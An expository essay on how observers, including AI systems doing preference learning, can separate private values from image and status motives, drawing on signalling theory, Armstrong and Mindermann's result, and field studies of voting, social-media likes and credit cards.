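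The image gain also depends on what excuses people might have. If colleagues think an employee may have missed the collection because she was ill, they will judge her less harshly for not giving. So if the analyst measures the image gain in a small office, where everyone knows who was at work that day, the estimate will be too large for a company whose staff often travel.

Payment can also change the meaning of a gift. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood donor programme. Without payment, 52 percent of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30 percent did, and when the women could give the money to a cancer charity, 53 percent did. Men's answers varied much less, between 28 and 37 percent. The groups were small, so these percentages are rough. The model would produce this pattern if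 women cared more than men about seeming compassionate. An analyst who assumed that payment doesn't change how much people value giving blood would have predicted that any payment would bring in more women.

### Countersignalling

In all these cases the image motive makes people do more of something than they privately want, but it can also make them do less. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) observe in *Too cool for school?* that people with the most to show often decline to show it, which they call countersignalling. For example, the newly rich display their money while old families find that vulgar, and mediocre students answer the teacher's easy questions while the best ones would be embarrassed to.

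Its explanation is that the audience usually has some other information. Suppose that the worst job applicants produce 400, the middling 700 and the best 900, that the worst and the best are equally common, and that an employer pays each applicant what he expects her to produce. The middling and the best have good school grades and can mention them at no cost. The worst would have to lie about their grades, which would cost them at least 300. The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss, who always recommends the best, never recommends the worst, and recommends the middling half the time.

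If the employer believes that only middling applicants mention their grades, a middling applicant who mentions hers gets 700. If she keeps quiet, she is equally likely to be taken for one of the best or one of the worst, which is worth (400 + 900)/2 = 650 on average, so she mentions them. One of the best applicants expects a good reference, so she keeps quiet and gets 900. If she mentioned her grades, the employer would take her for middling and pay her 700. The employer's belief is therefore correct. It can remain correct when references are less reliable. If the boss misjudges the best and the worst a quarter of the time, the best applicants still expect 712.5 from keeping quiet, slightly more than the 700 they would get by mentioning their grades.

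These applicants would stay silent even if they enjoyed talking about their grades, as long as the pleasure was worth less than 200. An analyst who saw only their silence would infer that they disliked it. Similarly, someone from a famously rich family might enjoy a flashy car, with a private value of 0.5 in the units of the office example, but lose 1.5 because her friends would think less of her for it. She would buy it 27 percent of the time, and the analyst would estimate its value to her as −1.0. If her friends would never know, she would buy it 62 percent of the time.

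Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea on students, mostly at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, sixteen players drew slips that assigned high skill to four of them, medium skill to eight and low skill to four. Each player chose a good or a bad grade, and a computer then paid them the average productivity of everyone with the same grade and test result. High-skill players received a small bonus for choosing the good grade, so they should always have chosen it if their image didn't matter. The test result was random in some sessions, but in others high-skill players always passed and low-skill players always failed, so the audience had information besides the grade.

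Players behaved similarly at first in both kinds of session. By the last round, slightly more than half of the high-skill players turned down the good grade and its bonus when the test was informative, and hardly any did when it was random. An analyst who saw only the informative sessions would have concluded that these players were mildly averse to good grades, even though the experimenters paid them extra for choosing one. The evidence for the full theory is weaker, because medium-skill players also chose the good grade less often in the informative sessions, and the last-round difference between them and the high-skill players could have arisen by chance about 12 times in 100.

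Countersignalling makes it especially risky to assume that an estimate of someone's goals will hold with a new audience, because concern for image can discourage an action in front of one audience and encourage it in front of another. A well-known surgeon who never mentions her qualifications at her own hospital may bring them up quickly in a town where nobody has heard of her.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

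With 100 public decisions from the office collection, the analyst's estimate would usually fall between about 0.56 and 1.44, and with 10,000 it would usually fall between 0.96 and 1.04. The extra records make him more certain that giving is worth 1.0 in public. If he still takes this for the private value, he also becomes more certain of something false, and a private value of −0.5, which looked unlikely after 100 decisions, looks impossible after 10,000.

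This is an identification problem. Public choices reveal only the sum of private value and image gain, so no amount of data on them can determine either one. A private value of 1.0 with no image gain fits the choices exactly as well as a private value of −0.5 with an image gain of 1.5, or −3 with 4. Only a different kind of observation, such as the same choice made when no one is watching, can separate the two.

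Averaging over many people doesn't get round this. In Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, a government or charity watches how much a whole community contributes to a public good and tries to infer how much people value it. The community in the model is so large that individual quirks cancel out completely. In the version where people simply differ in their tastes, the average contribution is

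average contribution = general public spirit + value placed on this good + visibility × informativeness × average concern for image

Informativeness is how much an extra unit of contribution improves the audience's opinion of the contributor. The observer knows every term except the value people place on the good and their average concern for image, so he has to guess their concern for image to work out how much they value the good. If he guesses that the average concern for image is 1.0 when it is really 1.4, and visibility times informativeness is 1, he overestimates the value of the good by 0.4, even though he has watched everyone. If visibility doubles and everyone cares equally about image, the error doubles to 0.8.

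Publicity makes it harder to infer people's goals from their contributions just when it is most effective at getting them to contribute. When some people care much more about image than others, as Bénabou and Tirole point out, an individual's generous act in front of a large audience is weaker evidence of generosity than the same act in front of a small one.

### When the observer doesn't know how people plan

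These calculations all assume that the employee follows the softmax rule, which allows only for random mistakes. Real people also make systematic ones, such as underestimating how long a job will take. An observer may therefore have to work out both what a person wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both.

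One model describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only her behaviour, and a planner and reward function are compatible with it if together they produce exactly that behaviour.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof pairs an arbitrary reward function, such as a wish to be as poor as possible, with a planner that ignores it and always outputs what the person was observed to do. This pair fits the behaviour perfectly. The theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

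A machine that is supposed to serve her could perform very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that, whatever the machine does, its performance would be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference is known as Occam's razor. A natural hope is that the planner that ignores its reward function is an absurdly contrived theory, and that the truth is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any:

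- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and she always fails.

Any program for the true pair can also compute her behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code can then construct any of the three absurd pairs from that behaviour. The shortest program for each absurd pair therefore can't be much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits her behaviour, including the true one.

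The true pair is probably much longer, although the paper argues for this without proving it. A realistic planner has to include every human bias in the right amount. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that correctly separated wants from errors would have to contain details like this, while the absurd pairs need no such detail beyond what is already in the behaviour.

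Preferring the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish wanting something from wanting its opposite. If a person competently pursues one goal, her behaviour equally fits someone who has the reverse goal and pursues it as badly as possible. These two explanations are about equally simple, because the programs that describe them differ by only a couple of minus signs.

In the paper's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want his money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want his affection, think from his manner that he will win, and hope to flatter him by losing. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call.

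The office collection is open to the same doubt, even after the analyst has seen people give 73 percent of the time in public and 38 percent in private. He took the difference of 1.5 as the value of being seen. But perhaps the employee doesn't care what her colleagues think and gives because she gets nervous when they watch. Or perhaps giving is worth 1.0 to her, and when she is alone she yields to a temptation to keep the money. All three accounts fit both figures, and they would also agree for every other audience if her nervousness or temptation varied with the audience in the right way. But the best way to help her depends on which account is true. If she values being seen, she might like her gifts to be more visible. If she gets nervous, she would be glad to see the public collections stop. If she is tempted when alone, she would welcome the anonymous monthly donation.

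### What the result assumes, and the replies

The result depends on the choice of programming language. If someone invented a language in which a single character stood for the true pair, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which a short program can turn one pair into another. Ordinary programming languages qualify, so this restriction is hard to object to. The measure of simplicity matters more. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who introduced Armstrong's informal version of the argument on the forum LessWrong, found the proof suggestive but warned that it is specific to program length and does not clearly extend to the methods that machine learning uses to keep models simple. An appendix to the paper covers measures that also count a program's running time, and the result still holds for at least the first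 absurd pair.

People work out each other's goals every day. From this, the paper concludes that they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. It calls these normative assumptions because they include views about what counts as a mistake. The practical question is how many of them a machine would need.

One reader of Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer people's goals from their actions. He said he had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, which was enough to reject the theory that he always does the opposite of what he wants. He proposed collecting many such examples of what people would or wouldn't choose, and fitting a reward function to them. Armstrong agreed that this would rule out many reward functions, but doubted that all the remaining ones would be safe.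 He said that nobody had spelled out the necessary assumptions in enough detail to make inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) work, and added that he wanted to rescue the method rather than abandon it.

The reader is right about the absurd pairs, which hardly anyone would take seriously as accounts of a human being. But the sandwich example doesn't help us choose between the three accounts of the office collection, because in all of them the employee is fairly sensible and would never stab herself. To separate an image motive from a bias, the labelled examples would have to include cases where someone already knew which of the two explained the behaviour.

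In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two sets of modest assumptions on simulated agents. The agents moved around a grid with good and bad squares, and each had a built-in flaw, such as overconfidence or a habit of giving in to nearby temptations. Both sets assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also assumed that the agent is close to optimal, and the other that the observer already knows its rewards in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how the agent plans from its behaviour and used this to infer the unknown rewards.

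This avoided the impossibility result and could recover rewards better than a method that assumed the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracies hurt the results far more than learning the bias helped, so an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better. This was a limitation of 2019 planning networks, and Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve as the networks did. The methods would still need the assumptions even with better networks.

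Shah and colleagues use tasks with known rewards, and a similar approach is possible for image. Suppose a charity will print a donor's name for an extra 20 pounds. The cause gets the same gift either way, and being named on a list presumably has almost no private value, so a donor who pays the extra gives direct evidence of her image motive. Applying that figure to her other choices requires assuming that she cares about image in the same way when she makes them. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people may have different habits for different kinds of task. For example, a woman who pays to have her name on a hospital wall may be happy to drive an old car.

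## Deciding whether the wish for status counts as a goal

An analyst who subtracts 1.5 from the worth of a public gift assumes that being seen to give isn't part of what the employee wants. But she may enjoy her colleagues' good opinion as much as she enjoys music, and any analyst would count music as part of what she wants.

For some purposes it doesn't matter who is right. An economist who only needs to predict next month's public collection can use the whole 1.0 without examining the giver's motives. It matters when someone acts on the estimate, as a government does when it sets a tax or an assistant does when it spends a person's money. The government or assistant could count the person's wish for status in full, leave it out because it sets people against each other, keep only what she wants status for, or keep whatever part of the wish she would endorse on reflection.

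### Counting it in full

The simplest argument for counting status as a goal is that people want it. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), lists it among the things people really want, along with money, success, and other people's love and respect. He adds that people want to have these things, not just to believe they have them. A man who learned that his friends had only pretended to respect him would feel that he had been missing something, even if he had been happy.

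Harsanyi also argues that an observer has to define a person's interests by her own preferences, or at least by those she would have if she knew the facts, because he has no rational grounds for substituting his own. An analyst who excludes her wish for status because he finds it petty is replacing her preferences with his.

Counting the wish for status in full causes problems when people's wishes conflict. In the earlier example of two neighbours and one kind of car, each is better off by 1 if she buys the car, so an assistant that served only her would buy it. Two such assistants would leave both neighbours at −1, because each would estimate its owner's wishes correctly but ignore the harm to the other neighbour.

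### Leaving out pride and envy

In his 2019 talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, Stuart Russell starts from the principle that a robot's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. Later he makes an exception and proposes to "zero out" preferences that amount to negative altruism, meaning a wish for other people to do badly. His examples are sadism and "pride/envy".

Pride and envy seem milder than sadism, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose a woman's own comfort is w, her neighbour's is v, and she also cares about the difference between them, with a weight of p. Her total is

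w + p(w − v) = (1 + p)w − pv

The last term is a negative weight on her neighbour's comfort. If p is 0.5, a machine that served only her could do equally well by raising her comfort by 1 or lowering her neighbour's by 3, and the second might be easier. Setting the last term to zero removes this incentive to harm the neighbour.

Harsanyi wanted to leave antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice out of any calculation of the general good, reasoning that goodwill towards one person doesn't oblige anyone to help her hurt another. In his 1992 paper, he removes external preferences, which concern how other people's lives go, from the total for society, but doesn't insist on removing them from the account of what each person wants. Envy can therefore be part of what a woman wants without giving anyone a reason to help her act on it.

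This seems to me the right place to draw the line, but a machine would have to know a lot to draw it there. It can't delete the rank term without first separating it from everything else, and it can't do that from public choices alone.

Some wishes for oneself can't be separated from wishes about other people. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses "laundering" preferences, which means filtering out objectionable ones before counting the rest. He treats personal preferences that rest on external ones, meaning preferences about other people, as a separate problem. For example, a man may want a house for himself on a certain street only because poorer families can't afford to live there.

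The exclusion also covers less than people might expect, because it applies only to the wish to rank above others. Someone can wish to be thought generous without wishing for anyone else to be thought mean. Whether one person's good image comes at another's expense is partly an empirical question.

### What people will pay to be recognised

In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) measured the value of public recognition in money. In their main experiment, members of a North Carolina YMCA, a charity that runs gyms, joined a scheme in which each visit during one month earned the charity a small donation. Some members also knew that at the end of the month the others would receive a list of names showing how often each person had come. Before the month began, members said how much they would pay to be on such a list, or to stay off it, for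 each number of visits they might make. The researchers acted on a few of these answers, chosen at random, so members had a reason to answer honestly.

Recognition raised attendance by about 17 percent. Members were willing to pay to appear on the list if they came often, and to stay off it if they came rarely. In the researchers' later experiments, students and online workers did a tedious task to raise money for charity, and recognition again benefited high performers and hurt low performers. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of these later experiments and found the results robust.

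Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how the image payoff changes with the number of visits. Suppose members compare each other with an average of 6 visits, and one member comes 10 times and another twice. If every visit adds the same amount to the payoff, the first might gain $2 and the second lose $2, so recognition is zero-sum. If each extra visit adds less than the one before, the first might gain $2 and the second lose $3, leaving the pair worse off. If each extra visit adds more, the first might gain $3 and the second lose $2, leaving the pair better off.

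At the YMCA the curve flattened, so people lost more from shame than they gained from pride when their attendance was recognized. A 2019 draft of the paper estimated that extending the scheme to every member would leave members worse off by between $1.23 and $2.15 for each dollar of payments needed to raise attendance by the same amount. This estimate excludes any benefit from the extra exercise.

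These results count against both simple rules. An analyst who counts status in full has to include people who would pay to avoid attention, and he will miss them if he studies only those who seek it. An analyst who excludes status gets the same total if recognition is zero-sum, because the gains and losses cancel, but at the YMCA he would have left out a real loss. The wish to avoid humiliation is also much harder to call antisocial than the wish to beat everyone.

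The prices members name may be slightly inaccurate. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, point out that it is difficult to infer welfare from choices when choosing itself makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious. A member who badly wants her name at the top of the list might be embarrassed to pay for it, and so name a price below what the recognition is worth to her.

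### Keeping only what status is for

People often want status for what it brings, such as work, allies or a partner. Similarly, a student in Spence's model would skip the degree if employers could see her ability some other way. An observer could treat the wish for status the same way, by finding out what the person wants it for and looking for a less wasteful way to get the same result. This is attractive because signalling is often wasteful. But the purpose has to be one the person has now, not the function the desire served for their ancestors.

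Means can also turn into ends, which Harsanyi calls transmutation. An engineering student learns mathematics for his calculations and comes to love it. A lonely man sets out to make friends so that his life will be more pleasant, and comes to care about them. Harsanyi says the same process can lead people to centre their lives on seeking status or making money, at the expense of things they would value more if they thought about it.

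If a woman's wish for status has changed in this way, giving her the job or the allies won't satisfy it. The observer also can't dismiss the wish just because it began as a means, since the lonely man's affection for his friends began that way too. If the two cases differ, it is because the lonely man would be glad of the change if he thought it over, and she might not be.

### What a person would endorse on reflection

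Harsanyi's own standard is a person's informed preferences, the ones she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. A man who buys an expensive watch to impress his colleagues might stop wanting it on learning that none of them can tell it from a cheap one. Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, which include tastes that people pretend to have because they are fashionable, and may eventually convince themselves they have. If a man has talked himself into loving opera to please his friends, opera isn't one of his goals, although their approval may be.

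A more ambitious version is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in 2004. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and would act on the wishes that converged. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay, objects that it is very hard to be sure the process would converge at all, or that it would converge on a single answer.

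Most people may not want to reflect in this way. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2021 that alignment researchers tend to imagine everyone as a kind of moral philosopher, unsure of their values and eager to work out the right ones. He thinks *The Status Game*, by the journalist Will Storr, describes most people more accurately. Storr describes morality as a game in which people win status by displaying virtue and treat their own group's rules as facts.

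Storr cites an American study in which only 31 of 11,672 organ donations were anonymous. This is weak evidence, because living donors mostly give to relatives or friends, who would almost certainly know who the donor was. His examples of how the rules of status change are stronger. Readers of *The Guardian* voted the birth control campaigner Marie Stopes their Woman of the Millennium, although she had also wanted to prevent people she considered unfit from having children.

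Dai fears what such people would do with an obedient and very capable AI. They might ask it to make them more moral, meaning that it should remove any doubts about what they already believe. He says part of him is more afraid of many futures in which researchers solve alignment than of one in which an AI wipes out life.

An alignment researcher replied in the comments that almost everyone's morality comes from something like a status game, including that of philosophers, whose circle gives status for different things. In this researcher's view, the game affects only the values people display, while their intrinsic values are largely genetic and fixed. The researcher says intrinsic values can be defined as those that make a person look most like a rational agent, and that most people's include some concern for others, in widely varying amounts. If this is right, an AI that found people's intrinsic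 values could ignore the values they display.

The definition would be convenient, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a problem for it, because behaviour fits too many combinations of values and mistakes. Dai asked why values should be thought of as fixed, and the researcher pointed to theories like Hanson's without making the case in detail. Status also remains among the intrinsic values. When Dai asked what the researcher's personal utopia would contain, the answer included high status for the researcher, to the extent that not everybody could have it.

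The researcher did suggest a way to stop such wishes from hurting others. An AI would arrange people's lives through two rounds of fair bargaining between them. In the first, it would evaluate each person's wishes as though everyone else's experiences were already as she would like them, so an envious woman would have nothing to gain by bargaining for her neighbour's ruin. The second round would use everyone's full wishes, envy included, but anyone could refuse a change and fall back on the first result. The envious woman could still outshine her neighbour if he got enough in return to agree to it.

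### Approval as part of conscience

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who studies how the brain learns, offers a reason why the wish for status is so hard to separate from a person's other goals. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of drives, such as gaining reward from food when hungry and losing it through pain. He calls one of these drives Approval Reward. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, and it makes a person feel good if the other seems pleased and bad if the other seems displeased. The effect then spreads to situations where the other person is absent and one only imagines what they would think.

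Byrnes believes that this happens to most people thousands of times a day. It makes them seek credit and status, but it also makes them follow social norms and take pride in doing so even when nobody is watching. He also uses it to explain patience. Someone saving for a car already feels proud of her plan and has probably told her friends about it, so she isn't simply giving up pleasure now for pleasure later.

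If Byrnes is right, an analyst who removed the whole image motive, including self-image, would remove vanity along with a good part of why people keep promises and stick to plans. Some of their kindness would remain, because Byrnes attributes it to a separate drive, Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's happiness pleasant in itself.

The account also makes reflection a less independent test than it seems. According to Byrnes, the desires people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols if their friends and idols could read their minds. A woman who decides on reflection that she is above caring about cars may think so only because her friends look down on people who do. Her considered view would then also come from the wish for status, the motive she was trying to judge.

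Much of this is speculative, because Byrnes bases it on small groups of brain cells that are still hypothetical. In the comments on his earlier post *Social drives 2*, a reader doubted that approval could explain why people punish those who break norms. The reader argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign of honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when two sisters want different dinners and their parents have to choose one. Onlookers learn that people get angry at things they think are bad, and after that a person can show what she values by getting angry on its behalf. The reader found this plausible, but it means that even norms can't be explained by approval without other drives.

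### A test for choosing a rule

An analyst can estimate private value, image and rank separately, and use all three for prediction, without first deciding whether the wish for status counts as a goal. When he uses the estimates to help someone, he can start by asking whether she would still want the thing if everyone else could have it too. A woman who wants a car as good as her neighbours' would be content if they all had good cars, but one who wants the best car on the street would not. Wanting the best car is a real goal, but the analyst should leave it out of decisions that affect the neighbours.

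Someone inferring a person's goals can ask whether she would still want the status if she got its benefits some other way. If she wouldn't, he should look for that other way. If she would, she wants the status for itself, and he needs to find out whether she is glad to want it.

Byrnes's argument suggests asking a person the same question three times: in private, then when she knows her mother will hear the answer, and then when she knows her colleagues will. If her answers differ, they probably reflect her audiences more than her own views. If she gives the same answer every time, that is fairly good evidence that the answer is her own, though not conclusive, because she may be answering to an imagined audience even in private.

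It can matter a lot whether we count the wish for status as a goal. Suppose a couple are deciding between a small wedding and a large one that costs £20,000 more. The extra friends, food and dancing are worth £12,000 to them. The guests' good opinion is worth £6,000, including £2,000 for the business that some guests will bring to the bride's firm. Having a wedding as good as those of the bride's cousins, who have always looked down on her side of the family, is worth £7,000. On reflection, she would happily do without the guests' admiration, apart from the business, but she still wants to match her cousins.

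| Rule | What the analyst counts | Net value of the large wedding |
|---|---|---|
| Count status in full | 12 + 6 + 7 | 5 |
| Leave out rank | 12 + 6 | −2 |
| Keep only what status is for | 12 + 2 | −6 |
| Keep what she endorses | 12 + 2 + 7 | 1 |

Counting everything she wants favours the large wedding, and counting only what she endorses favours it narrowly. The other two rules favour the small wedding. An analyst who counts only what she wants status for might also notice that an advertisement would bring in the same business for less money.

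The test supports the large wedding here. The bride doesn't need her cousins to have worse weddings than hers, and they would lose only their lead. Setting the whole rank term to zero would treat her wish for equal respect like a wish to humiliate them. But if she told her sister in private that she would love to stop caring what the cousins think, the 7 would also be removed, and the large wedding would be worth −6.

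## Comparing what people do when watched and unwatched

The £6,000 value that the couple placed on their guests' good opinion in the wedding example was an assumption. To estimate such a value, an observer needs a case where the audience for an action changes but the action's private value doesn't. If people then behave differently, the difference shows how much they cared about that audience. Researchers have looked for such cases in elections and on social media, and have created them in banks, schools and churches.

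### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a firm's Leeds office pins up a list of everyone who gave to the monthly charity collection, while its York office has never had one. Leeds takes its list down in January.

| Share of staff who give | December | January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 70% | 52% | −18 |
| York | 45% | 39% | −6 |

Giving in Leeds fell by 18 points, but part of the fall may have nothing to do with the list, since people have less money after Christmas. The York staff had less money too, and nothing changed about who could see their gifts. Their fall of 6 points is therefore an estimate of what would have happened in Leeds if the list had stayed up. Losing the list accounts for the other 12. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences:

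effect = (52 − 70) − (39 − 45) = −12

With many people and many months, they usually estimate the effect by regression:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × D(i) × After(t) + e(i,t)

Y(i,t) is what person i does in month t. The term a(i) accounts for some people being more generous than others, b(t) accounts for months in which everyone gives less, and e(i,t) is the unexplained remainder. D(i) is 1 for people whose audience changed and 0 for everyone else, and After(t) is 1 from the month of the change onwards. The coefficient β is the effect of the change in audience. In the Leeds figures, the effect of being on the list is about 0.5 in log-odds, the scale used earlier for the office collection.

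The method relies most heavily on parallel trends, the assumption that giving would have changed by the same amount in both offices if Leeds had kept its list. Nobody can check this directly, but an observer can check whether giving followed similar trends in both offices in earlier months. The result can depend on the choice of scale, because trends can match in proportion but not in points. For example, a hard winter that cuts giving by a tenth in both offices lowers it by 7 points in Leeds and 4.5 in York.

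The change must also affect nothing except who is watching. If Leeds replaced its list with a website that made giving quicker, the extra convenience would hide part of the effect of losing the audience. The York staff must not react to what happens in Leeds. The Leeds staff must know that the list has gone and be much the same people in both months.

An experimenter who randomly chooses which offices lose their lists, and includes enough offices, no longer has to assume parallel trends. The other assumptions still matter, and they cause most of the difficulties in the studies below. Even when all of them hold, β measures only the difference between two audiences, because whoever collects the money in Leeds still knows who gave.

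### Postal voting in Switzerland

Neighbours can see who turns up at a polling station. When the Swiss cantons (states) introduced postal voting, they made voting easier, but they also made it harder for neighbours to tell who had voted, because someone who stayed at home might have posted a ballot. Funk (2010), in *Social Incentives and Voter Turnout*, used the reform to look for people who had been voting partly to be seen.

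In an earlier paper, Funk had found that postal voting left turnout unchanged, although it made voting much easier. We would expect this if the loss of the audience cancelled out the gain in convenience. However, *The Impact of Postal Voting on Participation* (Luechinger, Rosinger and Stutzer, 2006) used the cantons' different starting dates to estimate that postal voting raised turnout by about 4.1 percentage points, from an average of 43 percent.

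Neither figure measures the image motive, because the reform made voting more convenient at the same time as it removed the audience. If the convenience alone would have raised turnout by 6 points, Funk's earlier result would mean that losing the audience lowered turnout by 6 points, and Luechinger and colleagues' result would mean that it lowered turnout by about 2. If the convenience added only 4 points, the second result would mean that losing the audience had almost no effect. Swiss voters do seem to respond to small costs. *The Elasticity of Voter Turnout* reports that turnout was 1.8 points higher when municipalities in the canton of Berne prepaid the 0.85-franc postage on the return envelope. Avoiding a trip to the polling station is presumably worth more to voters than a stamp, but we can't tell from this how much more.

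Funk's main hypothesis suggests a way round the problem, which is to compare villages with cities. She expects social pressure to vote to be strongest in small, close-knit communities, so postal voting should do less for turnout in villages. But villagers may also gain less from the convenience. According to the University of Bern's *Pre-franked voting envelopes as a nudge*, prepaid postage has hardly any effect in small communities, where the municipal letterbox is usually close by. The polling station is probably close by too, so a smaller rise in village turnout would be weak evidence of social pressure. A fall would be much stronger evidence, because an extra way to vote gives nobody a practical reason to stop voting.

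### Private likes on X

In June 2024 the social network X, formerly Twitter, stopped letting users see which posts other people had liked. Liking a post took one click both before and after the change, so this case avoids the main problem with postal voting. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people then became readier to like posts they would be embarrassed to endorse in public. The study used 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, with 324 million likes in total. The posts dated from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it.

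The researchers compared likes for risky accounts with likes for safe ones. The risky accounts belonged to politicians, political influencers, sex workers and people whom an American civil rights group lists as extremists, and the safe ones to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. For the risky accounts alone, they also compared likes with reposts, which had stayed public. The researchers measured proportional changes because some accounts get vastly more likes than others.

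Likes for the risky accounts rose by 1 percent relative to the safe ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.4 percent. They fell by 1 percent relative to reposts, with an interval from −2.5 to 0.5 percent. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. The researchers repeated the first comparison with posts from four months later and got a similar result.

Chuai and colleagues treated any change smaller than 1 percent as too small to matter and concluded that the true effect was nil. Their data aren't precise enough to support that conclusion, because a rise of 3 or 4 percent relative to the safe accounts would also fit. The comparison with reposts looks more precise, but a rise in likes would also have raised reposts, because X uses likes to help decide which posts to show people. If users had begun to like risky posts more often, more people would have seen and reposted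 them.

A large rise looks unlikely, but users may still care a good deal about their reputations. Whoever wrote a post can still see who liked it, so private likes don't help a user who worries about what that person will think. Other users may not have known that likes had become private. In a survey of 203 American users, Chuai and colleagues found that 46.5 percent first heard about the change from the survey itself.

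The same survey asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to like various posts if likes were public and if they were private. Privacy raised the average answer by 3 to 5 points for controversial topics such as abortion and gun control, and by 10 points for an account that posts adult content. It made no clear difference for art or for charities that fight hunger. Chuai and colleagues suggest that people are readier to say they would like such posts than to actually like them. Each person also answered both versions of the question, so they may have guessed that the researchers expected a difference.

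The survey and the platform data may conflict less than they seem. The average answer rose by 13 percent for politicians' accounts, from 23.5 to 26.5, and by about 4 percent for accounts about science and charity. If we take the answers literally, privacy should have increased likes for politicians by about 9 percent relative to those safe accounts. But only about half of the respondents had heard of the change before the survey. If only those people acted on it, the expected rise shrinks to about 5 percent, which is barely outside the range consistent with the platform data.

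Opposite reactions may also cancel out in the average. Some people avoid liking a politician's post because their colleagues might see it, while others like it so that their friends will. Making likes private would encourage the first group and discourage the second, so if the groups were of similar size, the total would hardly change. Checking for this would require records of individual users, but Chuai and colleagues had only the totals for each post.

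### Platinum cards and self-image

A bank's sales figures can't show why people want a platinum credit card, because the card usually comes with a higher credit limit and access to airport lounges. *Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment, run with an Indonesian bank, that separated the card from its benefits. The bank's callers reached 835 holders of its gold card and offered them everything that platinum customers get, for about $26 a year on top of their usual fee. Customers were randomly assigned to be offered these benefits on either a real platinum card or a new gold card that looked just like their old one. Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0 percent accepted, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered the upgraded gold card.

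The look of the card therefore added about 0.5 to the log-odds of accepting. The researchers estimate that customers valued it at about $15.50 a year on average, but they call this "merely suggestive", partly because it relies on a discount that the bank offered only to people who had already refused once. They also checked for distrust or offence by asking people who had turned down the gold offer. Only 1 percent doubted that the benefits would be the same, and nobody admitted to being offended. The sales pitch is a harder problem. Callers told platinum customers that "everybody will notice the difference", which may have created some of the extra demand.

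A second experiment made it less likely that people just liked the platinum card's dark purple design. The bank called 93 of its platinum customers about a possible diamond card, which would cost slightly more and have the same benefits. Among the 51 who heard only this, 21.6 percent said they would take it. The callers told the other 42 that people with lower incomes could now get platinum cards too, and 40.5 percent of them wanted the diamond card. The design was the same for both groups, but for the second, platinum had become a weaker signal of wealth. With so few customers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Some customers who had no thought of showing their card to anyone may also have wanted the diamond card in order to rank above the new platinum holders.

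Self-image complicates these results. Someone who keeps a platinum card in a drawer may still enjoy thinking of himself as a platinum customer. The gold card takes away both this pleasure and the chance to impress other people, so the gap between the two offers includes the value of each. People can still enjoy their self-image when they are promised privacy, so the observer counts it as part of the private value, as with secret gifts in the office collection.

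Bursztyn and colleagues found that, among customers with similar credit limits, those with platinum cards made 18 percent of their card transactions in restaurants, bars and other sociable places, against 11 percent for those with gold cards. Platinum customers didn't eat out noticeably more often, and the share of online purchases, which nobody else sees, was about the same for both cards. About half of the platinum customers also owned another card that offered cash back at restaurants. This looks like a sign that the wish to impress companions is the stronger motive. The bank hadn't assigned these cards at random, though, and people who enjoy showing off may have been more likely to get a platinum card.

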